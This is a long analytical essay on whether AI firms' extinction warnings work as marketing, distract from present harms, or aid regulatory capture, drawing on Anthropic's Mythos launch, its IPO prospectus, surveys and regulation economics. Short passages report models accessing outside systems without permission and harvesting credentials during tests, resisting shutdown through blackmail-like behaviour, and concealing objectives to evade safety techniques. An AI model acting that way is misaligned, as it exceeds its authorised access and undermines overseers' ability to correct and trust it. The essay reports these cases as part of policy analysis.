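Anthropic held back a much more capable model seven years later. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations. The company said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

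Anthropic feared that criminals would use such a model to find flaws and break into computers, so it wanted the people who maintain important software to have the model first. The partners in this programme, Project Glasswing, included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic also let in more than 40 other organisations and offered up to $100 million of free use.

This was excellent publicity, whether or not Anthropic planned it. Some of the world's largest software buyers were trying the product, and the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve discussed it with the heads of large banks. Sam Altman called the announcement "fear-based marketing" and compared it to telling people that you have built a bomb and then selling them a shelter. Altman runs OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, which restricted its own cybersecurity model to vetted users that same month.

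That spring, Bender told the BBC that the companies' warnings were part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power", as quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). But other people could test much of what Anthropic had claimed about Mythos. The UK's AI Security Institute ran the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which no earlier model had completed. Mythos completed it in three of ten attempts, although nobody was defending the network. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it had fixed 271 flaws that the model found.

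AISLE, which sells competing security software, gave small, cheap models the sections of code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had used as its best examples, and several of the models found the flaws too. This was a fair criticism of the idea that only Mythos could recognise such flaws, but finding one in a short extract is much easier than finding it in an entire operating system.

Later evidence also supported the general warning. In October, Anthropic told investors that criminals had used AI to find flaws and write malware in high-profile attacks. It also disclosed that four of its models had accessed real outside systems without permission during cybersecurity tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). In one incident, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and looked at someone's personal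 information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

The value of the publicity is hard to estimate. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May, about two and a half times as much. But its annualised revenue had already more than doubled, from $14 billion in February to $30 billion in early April, before Anthropic announced Mythos. Fast sales growth could account for most of the increase in valuation.

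In both cases, the developer was worried mainly about how people might misuse the model. Neither said that the model it was holding back could kill everyone. The cases are decent evidence that a developer can get attention by saying its model is dangerously capable, but much weaker evidence about warnings of extinction.

### Tobacco, nuclear power and hot sauce

Defenders of the warnings point out that companies in other dangerous industries have tried to avoid alarming the public, which suggests that fear is not good for business. In January 1954, American tobacco companies announced in more than 400 newspapers that they believed their products were not injurious to health. An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo that "Doubt is our product". Tokyo Electric Power, which ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, admitted the year after the 2011 accident that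 it had avoided stronger safety measures partly for fear of lawsuits and protests.

The comparison with cigarettes and nuclear power is not quite fair, because an AI system's danger comes largely from the abilities that make it useful. Lung cancer does not make a cigarette more satisfying, and a meltdown does not produce more electricity. In this respect, AI is more like very hot chilli sauce, which manufacturers sell in bottles with skulls on the label to customers who want the heat and do not expect the sauce to kill them. A warning about AI could similarly sell the product to people who believe that it is powerful but do not really believe that it is lethal.

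Once people take the warning literally, it stops being good advertising, as the labs' reported panic in September 2026 suggests.

Some critics use the tobacco comparison against AI companies. Guest (2026), in *We've been here before!*, argues that companies have often lied to sell their products and that there is good reason to think AI companies are knowingly misleading the public. Her argument is compatible with the defenders' comparison, because a developer could play down the harm its current chatbot does to users while warning about a model it has not built yet.

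In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while "less cautious" companies exist. He calls the AI companies' version of this "doom trolling". He argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they should stop building AI and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't, they are making millions of people anxious to enrich a few shareholders.

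The dilemma leaves out a developer that believes the warnings but thinks that stopping would only let a worse developer take the lead. That position may be mistaken or self-serving, but it is not obviously insincere. Newport's example also supports the other side more than he seems to realise. The announcement is absurd because it would make Ford sell fewer trucks, so he needs to explain why fear would increase sales of AI when it would ruin sales of cars.

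### Would the plan make sense?

A developer that wants to look powerful has easier options than warning of extinction, such as publishing test results, showing what customers have achieved or promising to cure diseases. Newport wants companies to explain the benefits of their tools and justify the costs, and he says they could promote even revolutionary products without talking about doom. If he is right, a developer that warns of extinction to look powerful is taking an unnecessary political risk.

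The warnings could also hurt a developer in court. If one of its models causes a disaster, the victims' lawyers could cite the chief executive's statements as evidence that the company knew about the danger. Silence is not always safer, because a company can also lose a lawsuit for failing to warn people. But warnings about human extinction are unlikely to protect a company from lawsuits over other harms, such as a model leaking someone's medical records.

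Alexander argues that such plots do not exist because they would be stupid. The argument works well against a deliberate plan. A chief executive would need to persuade investors that AI is powerful without persuading voters to ban it, and he would need the help of many employees, any of whom could resign and expose him. Jacob Coxon did resign, but he told the public that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone.

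However, companies sometimes do foolish things, and they can fall into habits without planning to. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, few legislators were paying attention, so a frightening announcement brought a small company a lot of publicity and did it little political harm. A developer that found such announcements useful then might have kept making them after they became more politically damaging. Serazio's phrase "intentional or not" covers this possibility, so Alexander's argument does not refute him.

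How others in the industry have reacted is further evidence that the warnings do not reliably help it. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups have been promoting the claim that safety warnings are a "psyop", perhaps run on behalf of large technology companies. He concedes that well-funded groups are also working hard to spread the warnings. If talk of extinction made all AI companies look more valuable, insiders who oppose regulation would have less reason to fight such talk. They seem to expect it to cost them more than it brings in.

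Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, researchers who want to stop the race to superintelligence, think the argument about motives is beside the point. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, they write that whether talk of danger is profitable "doesn't affect whether the danger is real".

Yudkowsky and Soares also dispute that developers are always frightening people. They think the labs routinely play the danger down. One of their examples is Altman, who in 2015 called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. They write that when he addressed Congress in 2023, he did not mention that threat and instead listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity. If he had thought that fear of extinction would win over Congress, this would have been an excellent chance to use it.

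### Anthropic's prospectus as a test

Anthropic published the prospectus for its share offering on 26 October 2026. The State of AI, a website about the industry, argues that until then the company had unusually little to lose by discussing existential risk, because doing so set it apart from competitors and nobody could sue over an essay. Investors can sue over a prospectus, so it should be a better guide to what the company is willing to stand behind.

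Business journalists had looked forward to this. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) listed satirical risk factors, including one in which management considered the collapse of civilisation "an acceptable cost of pursuing its noble mission".

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors filled 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, or 28%. SpaceX's filled 38 of more than 250 pages, at most 15%. Mills reports that Anthropic's section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta, and calls these "the wildest IPO risk factors in history". But Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that isn't accused of threatening humanity, used 50,400 words, so length alone shows little about how dangerous Anthropic thinks AI is.

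American law encourages companies to write long lists of risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the company's registration documents contained an important falsehood or left out an important fact, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Courts are also more forgiving of an optimistic forecast if the company included specific warnings with it.

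An extra warning costs almost nothing. Suppose that omitting a risk creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of a successful claim for a tenth of the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised. The expected cost is about $8 million, much more than a lawyer would charge to write the missing paragraph. Anthropic also had reason to mention extinction because its employees had discussed it publicly, and leaving it out would have looked like concealment.

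The prospectus can still help distinguish the theories, because lawyers have much less say over how much a risk is emphasized than over whether it is included. If Anthropic thought danger impressed investors, it would likely have presented the danger prominently and in its own voice, next to its claims about the market. If it mainly wanted to warn people, it would likely have been just as direct, and might have given a probability. If it mentioned extinction mostly for legal protection, the warning would likely be hedged and buried among many others.

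ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) prints in full the filing's main sentence on existential risk, which begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". The concerns are that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people build and run it without appropriate safeguards. Anthropic reports these concerns without saying whether it shares them. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, but the sentence doesn't include this estimate.

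Anthropic was much more direct about the benefits. It wrote that it believed AI would rapidly transform every sector of the world economy, with a greater impact than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors and the internet. This goes some way beyond Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. Anthropic did not need to mention the danger to tell investors how powerful AI would be.

Mowshowitz, who takes the danger very seriously, concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He noted that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treated the alignment of its models as an ordinary technical matter. He thought it wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. Journalists who found the warnings extraordinary could also be right, since they were comparing Anthropic with other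 companies rather than with what its own people say elsewhere, as Mowshowitz was.

Some details in the prospectus do fit the advertising theory. The founders' letter to shareholders says that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", which connects power and danger just as Serazio describes. Ortutay thinks AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, since the company courts business customers by stressing its concern for safety. This supports the last step of the argument, that customers trust the developer that warned them, more than it supports the idea that fear itself sells.

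Other disclosures would not reassure a bank choosing a supplier. Anthropic told investors that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways that resembled blackmail, including when they tried to resist being shut down. Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and Nolan reports that the company expects this may make it harder to measure how well aligned they are. Anthropic also told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

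Anthropic also told investors that its position on safety could damage its business. According to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company warned of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The government had already designated it a supply-chain risk because of its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic said the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. It also warned that an accident at any leading developer could turn the public against the whole industry.

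This is some of the best evidence that warnings are costly to the company that gives them, but the same legal incentives apply to it. Lawyers will list any possible loss from the company's safety policies and have no reason to list the gains beside it. The warning about backlash shows that Anthropic sees a serious cost, but it doesn't show that the cost exceeds what Anthropic earns from its reputation for caution.

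Some readers also found the emphasis on danger to the business too narrow. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the company had said little about the risks to everyone else, and proposed a second prospectus written for them. The law does not require one. Risk factors are supposed to explain how a buyer could lose money, so they present even human extinction as a risk to an investment.

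Overall, the wording fits legal caution best. It counts against the idea that Anthropic sees warning of extinction as a good way to impress shareholders, since the company had hundreds of pages in which to mention the risk explicitly and chose to be vague. An advocate of the advertising theory could reply that investors had already heard the warnings from Amodei and Hubinger, and that the press would repeat them anyway. That is true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because explicit and vague warnings would both support it.

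The warnings did not stop investors from buying. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News. Stan notes that Anthropic's shares rose on their first day even as American share indexes hit seven-month lows. But SpaceX raised nearly as much with less than half as many pages of risks.

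## Do warnings of catastrophe hide present harms?

Bender and Hanna also complain that talk of doom distracts people from the harm AI does now. A warning could help a developer in this way even if it attracted no customers, provided it kept legislators occupied with extinction while employers used AI to reject job applicants unfairly, criminals used it for fraud, and developers underpaid the workers who label their data.

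Critics claim that talk of extinction takes attention, money or legislation away from present harms, and that developers benefit as a result. To show this, they have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. People might have talked no more about discrimination even if nobody had mentioned extinction. The benefit to developers would come mainly from timing. A law against biased hiring software costs companies money now, while a law on superintelligence may cost them little until somebody is close to building it.

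### AlgorithmWatch's account

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decision-making, published a forceful version of this claim in April 2026. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with the American cigarette makers who decided in 1953 to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives use a new tactic of drawing attention to harms that might happen, which makes the harms already happening look small by comparison.

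Kayser-Bril's main example is the European Union's AI Act. He writes that in early 2023 politicians were discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes, and that the Act, then under negotiation, threatened AI companies' profits. The open letter followed in March and the statement on extinction in May. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's words and praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act. He adds that a US government document from 2016 and a Commission document from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI.

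This order of events fits his explanation, but it does not show that the warnings changed the law. Von der Leyen might have wanted a weaker Act because she feared losing investment to other countries. The older documents predate ChatGPT and may have left out societal collapse because AI was much weaker then. The March letter also seems an unlikely start for an industry strategy, since the heads of the leading companies had not backed it. Better evidence would be successive drafts of the Act that removed protections against present harms, with records showing that officials removed them because they were thinking about extinction.

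Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked than that they plotted to spread it. He thinks politicians and journalists probably found it easier to relate to than statistical bias. AlgorithmWatch's formal position is milder than his article. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that the group also takes long-term risks seriously, and they criticize extreme positions, both optimistic and pessimistic.

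### An experiment with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and the samples were balanced for ideology and gender.

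One group read five headlines and opening passages about existential risks, a second read about immediate risks, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

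The table shows how the headlines about existential risks changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| The same (1–10) | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
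| The same (1–10) | | | +0.14 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In all groups, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

Only the fall of 0.42 points in May supports the distraction claim, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction (*P* = 0.051). It did not recur in June, and the 95% confidence interval for the June estimate, roughly −0.2 to +0.4, makes a fall as large as May's unlikely. However, participants in June rated every statement instead of one chosen at random, so the experiment was not an exact repeat.

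Participants also saw only five headlines, far fewer than people see over years of news. And they didn't have to prioritize one kind of harm over the other, since they could rate both nine out of ten. Hoes was careful in her conclusion, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

Institutions have to choose between topics in a way that survey participants do not. If a committee can hold ten hearings and devotes three to rogue AI, it has seven left for everything else, even if its members are as worried about discrimination as ever. But alarm about rogue AI might also persuade the chair to hold more hearings, or to take the three from an unrelated topic such as farm subsidies. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accordingly treats the experiments as evidence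 against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

### Newspapers, legislatures and donors

Journalists have written much more about present harms than about extinction. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. About 51% covered societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation, and 33% covered legal risks such as privacy violations and discrimination. Only 7% covered existential risks, but that was almost four times the share that covered environmental risks. A language model sorted the articles, and it put about 15% of the harms in a test sample into plainly wrong categories.

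Vague warnings may hide present harms more than warnings of extinction do. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that coverage became more alarmed after ChatGPT's release, and that journalists more often mentioned "AI risks" without saying which. Readers who are told only that AI is dangerous don't learn, for example, that a landlord's software may be rejecting their applications unfairly.

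The pattern in American government is similar. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 684 federal laws, bills and other documents from January 2020 to January 2026. Discrimination appeared in 87 of them, and AI that pursues its own goals in 38. Fraud appeared in 160, though the correct count may be 112 because an appendix swaps the definitions of fraud and weapons. Detailed measures against discrimination appeared in 37 documents, compared with 10 for AI that pursues its own goals.

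These figures depend on what counts as a catastrophic risk. Dangerous capabilities, a category that includes helping to develop weapons and deceiving people, appeared in 123 documents, more than discrimination did. Labour also received little attention, with only 36 documents on inequality and worse jobs.

State governments paid even less attention to rogue AI. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) covers the reports of 18 state committees on AI. Eleven committees raised discrimination and eight raised fraud, but none raised AI pursuing its own goals.

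National defence may draw more of Congress's attention away from present harms than warnings of catastrophe do. Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam (2025), in *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, counted 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Most came from annual defence bills and applied to national security. If present harms dropped off the agenda, fear of China could explain it more easily than fear of extinction.

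Predictions about jobs could also distract from how employers treat workers now. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of debates about AI and work in 33 parliaments, found that job and income loss made up 53% of what members said about threats, while control over workers made up 20%. Some of those job losses have already happened, so this is only weak evidence that predictions draw attention away from present harms. But it shows that a forecast of very capable AI could do so without mentioning extinction.

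These counts are all snapshots or totals, so they show that present harms still get attention but not whether worry about extinction has reduced it. Without that worry, discrimination might have appeared in 120 federal documents instead of 87. A better test would follow the same newspapers and committees over time. Researchers could check whether those that focused most on Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 then reduced their attention to discrimination and fraud the most.

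Existential risk has done better with donors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take it seriously, and that people trained with this money found work in AI labs, think tanks and the federal government. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the Future of Life Institute alone received more than $600 million. This money came at the expense of work on present harms only if the donors would otherwise have paid for that work. Someone who gives because she fears extinction might well have given to pandemic prevention instead. Competition for jobs is the stronger concern, since a congressional office that hires a specialist in existential risk may not have a position for a specialist in employment discrimination.

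### The premises of the argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the distraction argument from articles and interviews. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in the answer. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- Hype and investment increase.
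- Technology executives dominate the policy debate and argue for self-regulation.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians concentrate on laws about future AI.

A further premise is that these effects, if they occur, distract from present harms. The philosophers ask whether each effect occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from those harms.

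Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise than talk of extinction. More investment also would not necessarily distract from present harms, since some of the money could pay for work on them.

Executives do have a large say. Leach (2026) found in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* that participants in a series of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024 overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Swoboda and colleagues attribute such prominence to the companies' existing power and money, and point out that executives in other industries have dominated policy debates while playing down risks. The part about self-regulation is also out of date. By September 2026, the executives who warned of catastrophe were asking for outside rules, while Zuckerberg preferred self-regulation.

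The evidence on how companies steer discussion is mixed. Swoboda and colleagues note that Google's chief executive publicly called biased output from its Gemini model "unacceptable" in 2024, but this shows only that a company will discuss a present harm after an embarrassing failure. They also cite a complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks to regulators, which is weak evidence of which risks the company preferred to discuss in public. Altman's silence about extinction when he addressed Congress in 2023 is better evidence for their side. But the essays and interviews of 2026 fit the critics' description more closely.

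The philosophers' best legislative example is California in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed largely at catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses. These cases count against the idea that politicians had stopped acting on present harms. They do not rule out that catastrophic risk took some attention from other issues, since California's legislators spent time on SB 1047 that they could have spent on something else.

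The remaining premise is that attention to one risk reduces attention to another. Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention is not always a fixed quantity, and that worry about extinction may lead people to examine AI's other dangers. They concede that some trade-offs may exist. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data might help reduce discrimination but do nothing about existential risk.

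They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, which seems right for the evidence they had, most of it from 2023 and 2024. But a critic does not need to show all four effects. If warnings of extinction were leading politicians to neglect discrimination, the criticism would hold even if investment had not risen.

### Does fear create demand for restriction?

Swoboda and colleagues also argue that distraction would be a risky strategy for a company, because frightened voters may ask for more regulation now. Surveys give this some support. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a nationally representative American survey from 2023 and found that perceived risk played a significant part in people's support for slowing or banning advanced AI. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024)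 compared 400 American voters with 120 AI experts. The voters thought AI's risks were more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and were more inclined to slow development down. Neither survey shows that fear caused the demand for regulation, because someone who distrusts technology companies may both see more danger and want more rules.

A small survey at Harvard measured opinions before and after people heard the case for extinction risk. In March 2026, about 180 people attended an event where Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk, then answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin and questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the answers of the 89 people who completed the survey both times. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment,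 if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered them. Nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. In a 2023 national poll, 70% had agreed with the same statement.

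These people had chosen to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and about half the audience is missing from the results. There was no comparison group and no follow-up survey on whether the change lasted. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who is also one of the two researchers. The survey had no question about regulation, and its sentence about a global priority is the one that Altman and Amodei signed in 2023.

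Fear of extinction may also be a poor way to mobilise people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that fear of extinction has not produced sustained public pressure, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, a developer that wants to avoid regulation should prefer talking about extinction to talking about unemployment, which would support the claim that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms. But they wrote before Coxon's warning alarmed Congress.

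Some of the demand for restrictions on AI may come from fear of losing jobs. In a Gallup poll in February 2026, reported by Semafor, nearly one in five American employees thought it at least somewhat likely that AI or other new technology would eliminate their job within five years. These employees have an obvious reason to want regulation, though Gallup's question was not about that.

If fear does increase demand for restriction, it costs developers money, but they could still gain overall. Suppose a law against discriminatory AI would cost a developer $20 billion, and a testing rule for advanced models would cost it $2 billion. If warnings of extinction make the testing rule 50 percentage points more likely, their expected cost is $1 billion. The developer still gains if the warnings also make the discrimination law more than five points less likely, a change too small for any of the studies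 above to detect. But if the warnings also add one percentage point to the chance of a ban that would destroy a $500 billion company, their expected cost rises to $6 billion, and the discrimination law would have to become more than 30 points less likely. Distracting legislators from present harms is therefore profitable only if the warnings frighten them into passing a cheap rule without leading them to consider an expensive one.

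## How could safety rules benefit the companies that ask for them?

A safety rule that costs a developer little could even raise its profits if the rule costs competitors more. Economists have studied this possibility in other industries for half a century. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shifts its regulation away from public welfare and towards private gain. Critics who accuse AI developers of it usually say that the developers frighten governments into writing rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow.

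### What industries want from the state

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He listed four favours an industry may seek from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. Butter producers, for example, would like the state to suppress margarine, a substitute for butter.

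Established firms would often rather control who enters their industry than receive a cash subsidy, because newcomers can claim a share of the subsidy. Some of Stigler's best evidence came from licensing. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new major carrier to start since 1938.

Stigler also looked at rules that seemed to serve the public. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the railways. Concern about road damage could explain a weight limit, but it hardly explains why the limit depended on how many stations a truck served. Details like this are better evidence of capture than a company's support for a rule.

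Industries do not get everything they want from regulation. Stigler observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so rules often favour them. Under American quotas for oil imports, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day, while the largest could import 3.8%. He also accepted that some measures, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, plainly hurt the industry.

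Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. An anniversary essay in ProMarket praises his work but argues that his most famous line claims too much. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman takes the softer view that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still reduce competition. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a drug works far more easily than small ones can, and many small banks disappeared after the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 raised their costs. If Peltzman is right, a safety rule isn't necessarily bad just because large AI developers would gain from it.

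### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company that wants protection from competition can let other people argue for it. Bruce Yandle described how this works in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). When he reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, he expected businesses to welcome his attempts to remove expensive rules, but some were afraid he would succeed.

Yandle's example is a law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for it because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support it because it shuts their legal competitors for a day. Regulators are content because the law is easy to administer.

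In AI, the Baptists would be campaigners who fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers would be developers whose rivals would suffer most from the rules. The two groups can support the same rules without a secret agreement, and the Baptists can be sincere and even right. A single company can also employ both. Opponents of regulation may form a similar alliance between programmers who believe in open software and investors who want to avoid compliance costs.

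### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why a large company might welcome a rule that raises its own costs as well as its competitors'. A company that tries to ruin a competitor by cutting prices loses money at first and may never get it back. Raising the competitor's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the competitor survives, because the competitor will produce less and the large company can then charge more or sell more. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the large company almost nothing.

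Their model has one large company and many small rivals. Suppose the cost of making one more unit rises by $1 for every small rival, and the large company keeps its output the same. The market price then rises by

1 / (1 + *ε* / ((1 − *σ*) × *ε*ₛ)) dollars

Here *σ* is the large company's market share. When the price rises, *ε* measures how strongly customers cut their purchases, and *ε*ₛ measures how strongly the small rivals expand. With *σ* at 60%, *ε* at 1 and *ε*ₛ at 2, the price rises by about 44 cents. The large company gains if its own cost per unit rises by less than that.

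Much of the cost of a safety rule is fixed, however. A developer may have to run the same tests and write the same reports whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Fixed costs reduce competition mainly by driving small companies out or discouraging new ones from starting.

Suppose that complying with a rule costs every developer $30 million a year. This is 0.3% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 60% for one earning $50 million, which would probably have to close. If legislators exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, the smaller company would avoid this cost.

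| Annual revenue | Cost with no exemption | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 60% of revenue | none |
| $400 million | 7.5% | none |
| $600 million | 5% | 5% |
| $10 billion | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Small entrants no longer face the barrier, and they gain a slight advantage because the largest company pays $30 million that they do not. The rule can still hurt medium-sized companies. A developer whose sales grow from $490 million to $510 million takes on a $30 million cost for $20 million in extra sales, so it might delay its growth or sell itself to a larger company.

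Even without the exemption, the largest company might not profit. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales, it needs another $150 million in sales to recover its $30 million. That equals the combined revenue of three of the $50 million companies, and some of their customers would go to other competitors. The rule would pay off far more easily if it stopped one small company from growing into a serious rival.

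### From licences to revenue thresholds

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI models above some threshold of capability. The agency could withdraw a licence if the developer broke its safety standards. Altman added that new rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source models.

A licence is a stronger barrier than a compliance cost because a newcomer cannot operate until officials approve, however much money it has. Stigler's airline example shows that officials can refuse new entrants for decades. The power to refuse approval makes licensing valuable to established companies, but it could also let an agency stop a dangerous model before its release. The effect on competition would depend on where the agency set the threshold for requiring a licence, which Altman left open.

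Later American laws didn't adopt his proposal. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparably severe harm, but they would not have needed permission to release one they judged safe.

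Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and then assembled a group of experts to advise on a replacement, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). He signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter of the two bills.

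SB 53 also applies above 10²⁶ operations but drops the $100 million test. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's main duties fall only on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and summarise their risk assessments. Smaller developers above the computing threshold only have to publish basic facts about their models, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law's civil fines do not apply to them.

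New York moved from the first kind of law to the second. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, originally covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train their most advanced models, and barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum fines by 90%. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible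 AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

| Design | Whom it covers | Control over release | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's proposal, 2023 | Developers of models above a capability threshold | Licence that an agency can withdraw | Not specified |
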